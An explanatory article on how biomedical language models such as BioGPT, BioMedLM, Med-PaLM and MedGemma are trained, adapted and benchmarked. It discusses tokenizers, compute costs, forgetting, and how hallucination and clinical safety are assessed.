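# Biomedical language models: how BioGPT, BioMedLM, Med-PaLM and their successors are built, and how their safety is assessed

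## What biomedical language models are

A biomedical language model is a computer program that analyses or writes text and is trained, wholly or partly, for medicine and the life sciences. People use these models to extract facts from scientific papers, answer medical questions, summarise patients' records and, with the newest versions, look up information in a hospital's database. The first well-known models that write text were Microsoft's BioGPT, Stanford University's BioMedLM and Google's Med-PaLM, all from 2022. Google released the latest, MedGemma 2, on 3 December 2026.

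General chatbots also answer medical questions, but Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024), in *BioMedLM*, gave practical reasons for building a specialised model. The large commercial models run on the supplier's computers, so a hospital has to send its patients' data over the internet to use them. The supplier can also withdraw the service at any time, and it keeps its training data secret. A hospital can avoid these problems by downloading a small model and running it itself. Whether such a model also gives better medical answers is contested.

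### Tokens, weights and training

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. A tokenizer splits the text into these pieces. The tokenizer of GPT-2, a general model that OpenAI released in 2019, splits "thrombin" (a protein involved in blood clotting) into "th", "rom" and "bin". BioMedLM's tokenizer, which the Stanford team derived from biomedical abstracts, keeps the word whole.

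The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In training, it does this on real text and receives a penalty of −log *p* at each step, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. To write an answer, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats, without checking the resulting sentence against the facts.

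A model's size usually means its number of weights, also called parameters, so a 2.7B model has 2.7 billion of them. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, starts from random weights. A checkpoint is any saved copy of the weights, and training can resume from it. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on examples of a particular task, and it takes far less computation. Pre-training BioMedLM took 128 high-end graphics processors a little over six days, but one such processor is enough to fine-tune it.

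Developers build most medical models by adapting a general model that someone else trained, called the base model. They can do this in several ways. Continued pre-training gives the model more practice at next-word prediction, using medical text. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of requests paired with good answers. Distillation trains it to imitate the output of a larger model, called the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make answers that earn a higher reward more likely.

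### Models that label text and models that write it

Before 2022, most biomedical language models were encoders based on a Google model called BERT. An encoder is trained to fill in words hidden at random in a passage, using the words on both sides. Encoders are good at labelling text, such as marking every drug name in an article or sorting abstracts by topic, but they are not suited to writing answers. The two standard examples are BioBERT, which is BERT trained further on biomedical papers, and PubMedBERT, which was trained from scratch on 14 million abstracts from PubMed, the main search engine for biomedical literature.

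A generative model predicts each word from only the words before it, which allows it to write. In *BioGPT*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022) wrote that biomedical research had neglected generative models, citing studies in which GPT-3, the strongest general model of its day, did poorly on biomedical tasks. Their BioGPT model can also do an encoder's job by writing the label as a sentence. For example, it classifies a paper by completing the words "the type of this document is".

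Researchers still build biomedical encoders. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, released new ones for English and French and used older models as baselines. PubMedBERT, then five years old, still had the best score on three of their eleven English tasks, including recognizing anatomical terms and recognizing disease names. It did much worse at classifying long clinical documents (52% against about 61% for the new models) because it can take in only 512 tokens at a time. An old encoder may still be the sensible choice for a narrow labelling job on short texts.

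### The main generative models

BioGPT and BioMedLM were trained from random weights. Google instead built Med-PaLM by adapting a finished general model, two hundred times the size of BioMedLM, with a small set of examples from clinicians (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*). *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor built in a similar way from a newer base model, with far more examples. Google did not release the weights of either model. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) continued the pre-training of Llama 2, a general model whose weights Meta had made available for download, and its developers also released their weights.

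Google later released its own downloadable medical models. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a 4B version that accepts images and text, and a 27B version that accepts only text. Google has since added a 27B version that also accepts images. *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報), lists MedGemma 2's training data and hardware needs, and Faisal's *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (2026) covers its licence. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), from China, presents a text-only model whose training emphasises clinical inquiry, which means asking the patient for missing information before reaching a decision.

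| Model | Maker | Year | Size | Starting point | Medical training data | Availability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioGPT | Microsoft Research | 2022 | 347M | Random weights | 15 million PubMed titles and abstracts | Public code | Luo and colleagues |
| BioMedLM | Stanford, with MosaicML | 2022 | 2.7B | Random weights | PubMed abstracts and full articles, 34.6 billion tokens | Download | Bolton and colleagues |
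| Med-PaLM | Google | 2022 | 540B | Flan-PaLM | A small set of clinicians' examples | Closed | Singhal and colleagues |
| Med-PaLM 2 | Google | 2023 | Undisclosed | PaLM 2 | 193,000 exam questions; 64 consumer questions with long answers | Closed | Singhal and colleagues |
| Meditron | EPFL, Switzerland | 2023 | 7B and 70B | Llama 2 | Selected PubMed articles and abstracts; clinical guidelines | Download | *MEDITRON-70B* |
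| MedGemma 1 | Google | 2025 | 4B and 27B | Gemma 3 | Medical text and de-identified medical images | Download, on Google's terms | *MedGemma Technical Report* |
| MedGemma 2 | Google | 2026 | 26B, and E4B (about 4B) | Gemma 4 | Papers, health records, scans, pathology slides, heart traces, surgical video | Download, on Google's terms | 自由時報 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Baichuan, China | 2026 | — | — | Reinforcement learning and distillation from several teachers | — | *Baichuan-M3* |

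The larger MedGemma 2 is a "mixture of experts" model. It has about 25 billion weights but uses fewer than 4 billion of them for any one token, so it runs faster than you would expect for its size. It still needs about 58 gigabytes of memory, 自由時報 reports, so it belongs on a hospital server. The smaller E4B takes up 4 or 5 gigabytes when compressed and runs offline on a phone. Faisal notes that Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed version, so anyone who wants to use it in a clinic will have to test it first.

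Downloadable models also come with quite different legal terms. MedGemma 2 is subject to Google's own terms for health models and a separate policy on prohibited uses, while the general Gemma 4 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A developer who dislikes MedGemma 2's terms could start from Gemma 4 instead, but would have to repeat the medical training.

Of the models in the table, the MedGemma family has the clearest record of current use. According to 自由時報, people have downloaded its models more than 10 million times since 2025 and made over 1,000 derivatives. Downloads are weak evidence of use with patients, but the newspaper also names two projects. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi is developing and evaluating tools for outpatient triage and skin screening. In Tanzania, Jacaranda Health has fine-tuned MedGemma for a text-message service that lets pregnant women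 and new mothers report symptoms and receive nurse-approved advice. Google describes MedGemma 2 as a foundation for developers and warns against basing diagnosis or treatment directly on its output. Baichuan-M3 is also recent, and its developers list rare high-risk errors among its unsolved problems.

The others now serve mainly as research baselines. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released BioMedLM in December 2022 and announced a record score of 50.3% on MedQA, a test drawn from US medical licensing questions. It said that the model's text generation was for research only. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% that same month, and Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May 2023. The two Med-PaLM models are now known mainly by their published scores, because outsiders never had the weights and cannot rerun the tests. Meditron can still be run, but its base model is several generations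 old.

### The four exam tests

Papers on these models often report results on the same four tests. Singhal and colleagues combined these tests with three collections of questions from the public into a benchmark called MultiMedQA, and their descriptions of the tests are a convenient reference.

- MedQA consists of questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. Most describe a patient in a few sentences (age, symptoms, medications, examination findings) and ask for the likeliest cause or the best next step, with four or five options. The test set has 1,273 questions.
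- MedMCQA has more than 194,000 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, covering 21 subjects. They tend to be shorter than MedQA's and to turn on a single fact.
- PubMedQA supplies the abstract of a research paper and asks a question that the model must answer with yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled 1,000 of these, and 500 make up the test set.
- MMLU is a general examination in 57 subjects. Medical papers use six of them: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. Together these have 1,089 test questions with four options each.

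A typical MedMCQA question asks which fetal ultrasound finding is most strongly associated with aneuploidy, an abnormal number of chromosomes. The options are a choroid plexus cyst, nuchal translucency, a cystic hygroma and a single umbilical artery. The correct answer is the cystic hygroma, a fluid-filled swelling usually found at the neck. All four findings are associated with a higher risk, so a candidate has to know how they compare and cannot work out the answer from the wording.

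Scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable, because papers may use different versions of it, and a gap of a few points may not reflect a difference between the models. MedQA is easier with four answer options than with five. For MedMCQA, the Med-PaLM paper lists a test set of about 6,100 questions, while the Med-PaLM 2 evaluation used 4,183. One version of PubMedQA gives the model the source paper's conclusion. BioGPT scored 78.2% on that version, as Stanford CRFM pointed out, while BioMedLM scored 74.4% on the harder version without the conclusion.

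All four tests have a fixed list of answers, so a computer can mark them in minutes, but the scores are weak evidence of what a model writes when a patient asks an open question.

### Reliability, hallucination and clinical safety

An open-ended answer can go wrong in different ways, which require different checks. Suppose a woman says she takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks how much ibuprofen she can take for back pain. The usual nonprescription limit for adults is 1,200 milligrams of ibuprofen a day.

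The model might answer 1,200 milligrams and then, when she rewords the question slightly, 4,800. A reliable model gives the right answer however the user phrases the question and however often she repeats it. A test that includes each question only once cannot detect this unreliability.

A model might also state the correct dose limit every time but support it with a clinical trial that never took place. The invented trial is a medical hallucination, which is output that is false, or that the evidence or the patient's record does not support, in a way that could alter a clinical decision. Although the dose is correct, a doctor who believes the trial is real may trust the advice more than they should.

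The worst of these answers could well be the one with no false statement in it. The model gives the correct limit and cites a genuine source, but leaves out that ibuprofen taken with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Clinical safety concerns what happens to the patient if somebody acts on the answer, and this omission could kill her.

The categories overlap. A dose of 4,800 milligrams is false and dangerous as well as inconsistent. They are still worth separating because a model can improve on one and not on another. A reader can detect the changing dose by rephrasing the question, and the invented trial by looking up the reference. Noticing the missing warning requires knowing about the interaction and having the patient's medication in mind, which usually takes a clinician. The rating form that Singhal and colleagues gave to their clinicians has separate questions about content that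 should not be in the answer and content that is missing from it. The clinicians also rate how severe any harm could be, and how likely it is, if someone follows the advice.

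## Training from scratch on biomedical text

Developers who train a biomedical model from scratch start with random weights and choose all of its training text. They collect and clean the text, build a tokenizer from it, set the model's size, pre-train the model, and then fine-tune it for each task. Continued pre-training, which starts from an existing model, avoids much of this work, so developers need a reason to train from scratch.

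### The case for biomedical text only

The best-known argument for training from scratch came with PubMedBERT, at a time when most developers started from a general model because they assumed that more text could only help. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, argued that training on text from another field helps when the target field has little text of its own and the two fields are similar. Biomedicine met neither condition, since PubMed already had more than 30 million abstracts and was growing by over a million a year, and most web text looks nothing like them.

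They also gave two reasons why starting from a general-domain model might do harm. A model that starts from BERT inherits its vocabulary, which comes from Wikipedia and books and lacks many common medical words. Training also changes the weights in small steps from their starting values, so a poor starting point may have effects that later training never removes.

To test the idea, the team assembled BLURB, a benchmark of 13 datasets covering six kinds of task, such as finding disease names and classifying abstracts. They fine-tuned every model the same way. PubMedBERT scored 81.16 on average and had the best result on 11 of the 13 datasets. BioBERT, which continues BERT's training on biomedical text, averaged 80.34, and BERT averaged 76.11.

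The five-point lead over BERT is convincing because PubMedBERT scored higher on every dataset. The 0.82-point lead over BioBERT is much less convincing, though it is the one that matters for choosing between training from scratch and continuing to train a general model. BLURB averages scores by task type, so a tiny dataset can weigh as much as several large ones. More than half of the lead over BioBERT comes from a single sentence-similarity test with 20 pairs.

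The evidence on vocabulary is also mixed. A version of the model with BERT's vocabulary scored 79.96 against PubMedBERT's 81.16, but it had also started from BERT's weights, so vocabulary may not explain the whole gap. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a model on general text and then on PubMed, using the PubMed vocabulary throughout. It scored 80.03, no better than BioBERT.

The best-supported finding is that the general text contributed nothing. A model trained only on PubMed, with half of BioBERT's total computation, scored 80.23, about the same as BioBERT. Training from scratch was still no cheaper, because BERT was free to download and a developer who continued from it paid for only the second half of the computation.

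The argument for training from scratch is much weaker where medical text is scarce. Touchent and de la Clergerie describe the same debate over French models. One team trained DrBERT from scratch on 7 gigabytes of medical text. CamemBERT-bio, which continues training from a general French model, achieved competitive results with a smaller corpus and a fraction of the computation.

### Collecting and cleaning the text

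PubMed abstracts are the standard training text to start with because they are plentiful, free and fairly uniform. They need some cleaning. Gu and colleagues removed abstracts shorter than 128 words, which reduced their collection from over 4 billion words to 3.2 billion. For BioGPT, Luo and colleagues downloaded every PubMed entry updated before 2021 and removed those with a title but no abstract.

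More training text does not always improve a model. When Gu and colleagues added full articles, their corpus grew to 16.8 billion words and the model's BLURB score fell to 81.01. The score rose to 81.50 only after they trained for 60% longer. They suggested that full articles contain more noise than abstracts, and that the tests favour a model trained on abstracts because they mostly use abstracts themselves.

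The kind of medical text also matters. ClinicalBERT and BlueBERT were trained on hospital notes as well as PubMed, and they scored 77.29 and 76.27 on BLURB, barely above plain BERT. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and half-sentences that rarely appear in journals, so developers should choose a corpus that matches the documents the model will process. In languages other than English, finding enough text can be most of the work. *The Word and the Way* (2026) presents ChristBERT, a German clinical model for which the main effort was assembling a corpus.

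### Building the tokenizer

The developer next chooses which pieces of text will become tokens, usually by running byte-pair encoding on the corpus. This procedure starts with single characters, adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces to the vocabulary as a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has set. Frequent words become single tokens and rare ones stay split into several, so the vocabulary depends on the corpus.

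Take "acetyltransferase", the name of a family of enzymes. Gu and colleagues compared how three tokenizers treat it:

| Tokenizer | Text behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Wikipedia and books | ace / ty / lt / ran / sf / eras / e |
| SciBERT | Biomedical and computer science papers | acetyl / transferase |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed abstracts | acetyltransferase |

Each token is represented in the model's input by a list of numbers called an embedding, which is adjusted during training. PubMedBERT has a single token for "acetyltransferase", so it can store what it learns about the enzyme in one embedding. BERT splits the word into seven fragments and has to combine their embeddings, even though fragments like "ran" and "eras" also appear in unrelated words. SciBERT splits it into two chemically meaningful pieces.

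Keeping words whole also shortens the input. With the PubMed vocabulary, the average PubMedQA question and abstract shrank from 343 tokens to 293, and the average passage in a test on drug interactions shrank from 106 to 76. This saves computation and leaves more room in models that accept only a few hundred tokens.

Using a biomedical tokenizer seems to improve accuracy modestly. Bolton and colleagues trained small versions of BioMedLM, with 125 million weights, that differed only in the tokenizer. Over five runs, the version with GPT-2's tokenizer averaged 33.05% on MedQA and the version with the biomedical tokenizer averaged 34.98%, a difference of about 25 questions out of 1,273. Guessing would score 25%. The full BioMedLM is about 20 times larger than these test models, and a larger model may have less trouble with terms split into fragments.

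### Choosing the size

BioGPT and BioMedLM both follow the design of GPT-2. Each token enters as a list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden size, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from the current token and those before it. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares the current token's query with the keys, and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. The output is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each query and key. A second set of weights, the feed-forward network, then processes each token separately.

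A transformer layer with hidden size *h* has about 12*h*² weights: 4*h*² for attention and 8*h*² for the feed-forward network. BioGPT's 24 layers, with a hidden size of 1,024, therefore contain about 302 million weights. Its vocabulary of 42,384 tokens adds about 43 million more (42,384 × 1,024), which brings the total close to the published 347 million.

| | BioGPT | BioMedLM |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 32 |
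| Hidden size | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| Attention heads (parallel attention operations per layer) | 16 | 20 |
| Vocabulary | 42,384 | 28,896 |
| Weights | 347 million | 2.7 billion |
| Tokens per training step | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |
| Tokens processed in total | About 105 billion | 300 billion |
| Nvidia processors | 8 V100 | 128 A100 |

BioMedLM can process 1,024 tokens at a time, roughly two pages of text. That is enough for an exam question or an abstract, but not for a patient's full record.

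### Pre-training and its cost

A medical corpus may be too small for the model a developer wants to train. Developers usually train general models of BioMedLM's size on 300 to 400 billion tokens, but the PubMed collection contained 34.6 billion. Bolton and colleagues trained on it 8.67 times to reach 300 billion, without knowing in advance whether the repetition would help. The model's predictions on text outside the training data kept improving until training ended, so they concluded that the long training run had been worthwhile.

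In the team's trial runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights, the training error repeatedly shot up and did not recover. The cause was the 16-bit number format used for most of the arithmetic. The team switched to bf16, another 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of values with less precision, and the final run had no such failures.

A standard estimate of the computation that pre-training needs is

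computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For BioMedLM the estimate is

6 × (2.7 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.9 × 10²¹ operations.

BioMedLM's token count has to include repeated passes over the training data, so it is 300 billion, not 34.6 billion. Strictly, the parameter count should exclude the vocabulary embeddings, as in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026), but these are under 3% of BioMedLM's weights, so including them makes little difference here.

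BioMedLM's training run used 128 processors for 6.25 days, or 19,200 processor-hours. By the estimate above, each processor performed about 70 trillion useful operations per second, compared with an A100's rated maximum of 312 trillion in this number format. Someone planning from the rated speed would have expected the run to take about a day and a half. At a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the run would cost about $38,000, excluding failed trials and salaries. By the same formula, BioGPT needed about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a twentieth as many.

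### Fine-tuning BioGPT to extract facts

Much of the work on BioGPT concerns relation extraction, which means finding statements such as "drug A inhibits protein B" in a text and recording them in a database. Earlier systems produced their output in a code with special symbols. Because BioGPT had learned to write English, Luo and colleagues instead turned each database entry into a sentence.

If an abstract reports that the painkiller dextropropoxyphene inhibits the mu-type opioid receptor, the database entry lists the drug, its target and the word "inhibitor". For fine-tuning, the team rewrote this entry as "the relation between dextropropoxyphene and mu-type opioid receptor is inhibitor". When an abstract contains several relations, the model writes one such sentence for each, in order and separated by semicolons, and a simple pattern-matching program converts them back into entries.

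The team inserted nine "virtual tokens" between the abstract and the answer. These are embeddings that correspond to no word, which fine-tuning adjusts to prompt the model to begin extracting. They worked about as well as the best phrase the team wrote by hand, "we can conclude that". The sentence format had a clearer effect, scoring 44.98 on a test of chemicals and diseases, compared with 42.85 for the symbol code.

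These are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision is the share of extracted relations that are correct, and recall is the share of correct relations that the model finds. The results on three tests were as follows.

| Test | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Best other system | BioGPT | BioGPT-Large (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 37.39 | 40.2 | 44.98 | 50.12 |
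| KD-DTI (drugs and their targets) | 28.45 | 33.32 | 38.42 | 38.39 |
| DDI (drugs that interact) | 24.68 | 40.56 | 40.76 | 44.89 |

The comparison with GPT-2 is the most informative because the version in the table has almost the same architecture and size as BioGPT, so the leads of 8 to 16 points must come mainly from the biomedical text and vocabulary. BioGPT was still far too unreliable to fill a database unsupervised. On the test of chemicals and diseases, about half of the relations it extracted were wrong, and it missed nearly six in ten of the correct ones.

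BioGPT scored 78.2% on the easier version of PubMedQA, six points above the previous record. Part of that lead may have come from fine-tuning on extra questions with unreliable labels.

### Fine-tuning BioMedLM to take exams

BioMedLM's exam results come from rating each answer option. For each MedQA question, Bolton and colleagues joined the question to each of the four options and ran the four texts through the model. A small added component, trained on past questions, converted the model's final internal state for each text into a score, and the option with the highest score was taken as the answer. This method was several percentage points more accurate than having the model write its choice.

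For tests that supply a passage, such as PubMedQA, the BioMedLM team at first put the question before the passage. Accuracy rose considerably when they put it after. BioMedLM processes text from left to right, so when the question came first, the model processed it without any information from the passage.

BioMedLM's MedQA score rose from the original 50.3% to 54.7% in the 2024 paper, after the team added MedMCQA questions to the fine-tuning data. On MedMCQA, which has 182,822 training questions, BioMedLM scored 57.3%. Flan-PaLM, a general model 200 times larger, scored 57.6% with only a few examples in its prompt. A small model could therefore match a much larger one when it had many training questions.

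Comparing BioMedLM with GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size and similar design, is a fairer test of the biomedical pre-training. After fine-tuning, GPT-Neo scored 37.7% on MedQA against BioMedLM's 50.3%, and 66.1% on PubMedQA against 74.4%. PubMed also makes up about an eighth of GPT-Neo's training text, so BioMedLM's advantage came from concentrating on biomedical text. The size of the gap depends on the fine-tuning. In 2022, Stanford CRFM reported 33.3% for GPT-Neo on MedQA, about four points lower than the later paper.

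### When the models write freely

The developers of both models gave little evidence about the accuracy of the free text they generate. Luo and colleagues printed samples without scoring them, and judged BioGPT's descriptions of drugs to be more specific and professional than GPT-2's. That judgment was right, but several of BioGPT's descriptions were false. Given the prompt "BIIB-021", the name of an experimental cancer drug that blocks heat-shock protein 90, GPT-2 produced a garbled reference to a book about terrorism, and BioGPT described an anti-inflammatory drug that blocks the bradykinin B2 receptor. GPT-2's text is obviously useless, but a reader would have to be a pharmacologist or look the drug up to notice BioGPT's mistake.

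In another sample, BioGPT named hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and wrote that American and European regulators had approved it. Luo and colleagues presented the answer as a success, noting that MedlinePlus, a US government health site, mentions the drug. The US regulator had given only temporary emergency permission in March 2020, and withdrew it that June because the drug was unlikely to work. The European regulator never approved it for COVID-19.

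The original BioMedLM continues text in the style of a journal article and is poorly suited to answering questions. Bolton and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a version on more than 53,000 health questions and answers from public web pages and Wikipedia. They found its replies generally accurate but warned about invented numbers. For example, the model wrote that one American in ten is deficient in vitamin D, while the team's own check found 35%. A more serious fault, which the paper does not discuss, is that the model's reply about stopping diarrhoea recommends treating the cause but never mentions drinking fluids, although dehydration is the main danger.

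Stanford CRFM limited BioMedLM's text generation to research use and warned that the model was not ready for safe deployment in healthcare. In one of the centre's examples, a patient with shingles on the scalp asked when they could wash their hair. BioMedLM was supposed to condense the message into a short question for a doctor, but it wrote "What are the treatments for shingles?"

### What this route lacks

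The training text plausibly explains that mistake, since journal articles discuss treatments for shingles at length but rarely mention washing one's hair. A model trained only on PubMed misses much of the everyday knowledge and language that patients use, and even some basic science. Among the four MMLU subjects that Bolton and colleagues compared, BioMedLM was furthest behind Flan-PaLM in college biology (60.7% against 88.9%). They attributed its weak score to the difference between undergraduate topics and formal research papers.

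These models also cannot follow instructions without further training, because PubMed contains almost no examples of requests being carried out. BioGPT and BioMedLM need fine-tuning for each new task, so a hospital that wants both summaries and letters has to collect two sets of examples.

Small scale is harder to remedy. PaLM, the general model behind Med-PaLM, has 540 billion weights, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens. By the formula above, that took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about 500 times as many as BioMedLM needed. Even a developer with that much computing power would struggle to find enough biomedical text to justify a model of that size. General-purpose models soon beat BioMedLM's exam scores, and developers who wanted a medical chatbot mostly stopped training from scratch.

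### Where it persists: hospital records

Hospitals have a large supply of text that general models have not been trained on, because confidentiality keeps patients' notes off the web. These notes also look quite different from PubMed text. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared small models trained on such notes with large general models given only instructions and a few examples. The small models, with 345 million weights, were substantially better at extracting information from notes, even when fine-tuned on few labelled examples. However, the general models in that study are now old.

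Researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, have taken this furthest. Their first model, NYUTron, is an encoder trained on 7.25 million clinical notes. Its estimates include a patient's risk of dying in hospital and of being readmitted within 30 days. NYU Langone's Consortium for Operational Medical AI distributes the model to other institutions.

Its generative successor is Lang1, a family of models with 100 million to 7 billion weights. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained them from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's records and 627 billion tokens from the internet. About 11% of the text is clinical, whereas Gu and colleagues recommended training only on biomedical text. The internet text gives Lang1 some of the general language that BioMedLM lacks.

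The team built the ReMedE benchmark from 668,331 notes. Its five tasks are predicting readmission within 30 days, death within 30 days, length of stay, other illnesses, and whether an insurer will refuse to pay. Performance is measured by AUROC. For a yes-or-no outcome such as readmission, this is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who was not, so guessing gives 50%.

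Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did poorly on every task except predicting death, with AUROCs from 36.6% to 71.7%. After fine-tuning on examples with known outcomes, the Lang1 model with 1 billion weights beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64 to 6.75 percentage points. It also beat general models without fine-tuning, which were up to 671 times its size, by 1.66 to 23.66 points.

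The first comparison is fairer because the models on both sides were fine-tuned. It is good evidence that pre-training on hospital notes helps with hospital predictions, but weaker evidence for training from scratch, since a general model that continued its pre-training on the same 80 billion tokens might do just as well. Jiang and colleagues concluded that pre-training on records makes fine-tuning more efficient but cannot replace it, so a hospital still needs thousands of past cases with known outcomes. They also found that Lang1 worked well on records from another health system, which is reassuring because a model can easily learn the writing habits of one hospital. However, accurate predictions about past patients are not evidence that acting on such predictions would shorten hospital stays or prevent deaths.

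As of 2026, some developers no longer train models from scratch for written notes. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026), for instance, describes a clinical-note classifier that starts from general weights released by OpenAI, mainly to save computation. Training from scratch is still common for structured records, in which each token stands for an event such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a prescription. A general model's knowledge of English is of little direct use with sequences of codes.

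These models are small enough for a university group to build. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes one with 49 million weights that was trained on a single processor. Its training records contained about 290 million tokens, less than a hundredth of BioMedLM's corpus. The choice of tokenizer affects the size of these models much more than it affects BioMedLM's. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, the layers always have 115.6 million weights, but the total ranges from 132 million to 170 million depending on how the tokenizer divides the events.

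Such a model can predict an outcome by writing possible continuations of a patient's record. In *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling* (2026), the model generates 20 continuations for each patient, and the risk score is the share that end in a given event, such as death. With only 20 continuations, the estimate can move only in steps of about 5 percentage points, and chance alone can shift it by more than that. The researchers acknowledged that the method is noisy, and they lacked the computing power to repeat all their experiments with different random starting points. They also excluded continuations that ran past 4,096 tokens, which could distort the estimates for patients with long, complicated stays.

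## Continuing the training of a general model

A general model has already learned grammar, everyday knowledge and some medicine, so a developer who continues its pre-training on medical text pays only for the extra training. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues adapted a model with 7 billion weights to German medicine in about 250 processor-hours in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026). At $2 per processor-hour, that would cost around $500. Training BioMedLM, a smaller model, cost $38,000, although on slower processors.

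The best-known early examples are two English models, Meditron and BioMistral. Meditron was made in 2023 by continuing the training of Llama 2. BioMistral followed in 2024, when its developers trained Mistral 7B, a general model from the French company Mistral AI, on articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers. This English training text was of little use in German. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, April 2026) reports that BioMistral averaged 43.6% on four German medical tests, while a general Mistral 7B averaged 49.7%. The study also introduces a family of German models called DeFineMed and documents each step of the procedure.

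### Choosing a checkpoint and collecting the text

Most general models come in two versions, one trained only to predict text and one that has also had instruction tuning. Studies differ on which is the better starting point. DeFineMed followed BioMistral and chose instruction-tuned checkpoints. It used Mistral 7B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, in order to start with models that could already handle several languages.

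The team filtered the training text from FineWeb2, a public collection with 428 million German web documents. A general language model labelled about 260,000 of these as medical or non-medical, and three people checked 100 of the labels. The team then trained a small classifier on the labels and ran it over the whole collection. It kept 7.3 million documents, or 5.1 billion words. About 95% of what it keeps is medical by the larger model's labels, and it misses about a fifth of the medical documents. The text comes from the open web, and the team warns that it may contain misinformation.

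They also tested whether the filtering helped. Training on the medical documents raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on the four German tests from 59.1% to 64.9%. Training on a random sample of German web pages of the same size, under 1% of them medical, raised it to 61.7%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore seems to have come from additional training on German web text, so reporting only the total gain would overstate the effect of the medical text.

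### Setting the learning rate

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it almost to zero by the end of pre-training, so a model that resumed training at that rate would hardly change. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) therefore studied "re-warming", or raising the rate again over the first steps of the new training.

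In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), raising the learning rate again (re-warming) and then lowering it made models learn more of the new text but forget more of the old. Varying the length of the warm-up from zero to 2% of the training steps made no visible difference.

The DeFineMed team found training unstable and chose a long warm-up of 500 steps to a peak learning rate of 0.00002. Each step processed about 8.4 million tokens. Qwen2.5 7B was trained for 2,634 steps, or about 22 billion tokens over two passes through the corpus.

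### Forgetting and replay

When a model trains only on medical text, the penalty counts only its mistakes on that text. The training algorithm can therefore change a weight that also matters for arithmetic without any penalty for making the model worse at arithmetic. This loss of earlier abilities is called forgetting. In the November study, Doll and colleagues tested eight models on a German version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, before and after medical training. Seven got worse. Qwen3 4B, for example, dropped from 71.2% to 57.9%.

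Replay limits forgetting by mixing general text back into the training data. If a share *r* of the tokens is general, the algorithm minimises

(1 − *r*) × penalty on medical text + *r* × penalty on general text.

A change that improves medical prediction but ruins arithmetic now increases the second term, so the algorithm is less likely to make it. With *r* = 0.1, 9 billion tokens in a budget of 10 billion can be medical. Replay can protect only the abilities used to predict the general text, so arithmetic may still get worse if the sample contains none.

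*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. It cites a 2026 finding by Kotha and Liang that replaying general data can also improve performance on the new task. It also cites evidence that a model can forget many individual answers while its overall accuracy stays the same, so checking only average accuracy can miss forgetting.

*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) compared several other defences against forgetting on models with 8 billion weights. Models trained only on medical text with the standard methods all lost accuracy on MMLU. The paper's own method, which selects the training texts more carefully, kept general scores flat, though replay did slightly better on one test of word prediction. Another method, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for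 earlier tasks, reduced forgetting, but the model learned much less medicine.

### Restoring instruction following

Web pages and articles rarely contain a request followed by a helpful answer, so a chatbot trained on them becomes worse at doing what users ask. The developer can repeat the instruction tuning, which needs suitable examples. Merging the trained weights with those of the original chatbot takes fewer resources. Both German studies merged the weights, and neither used replay.

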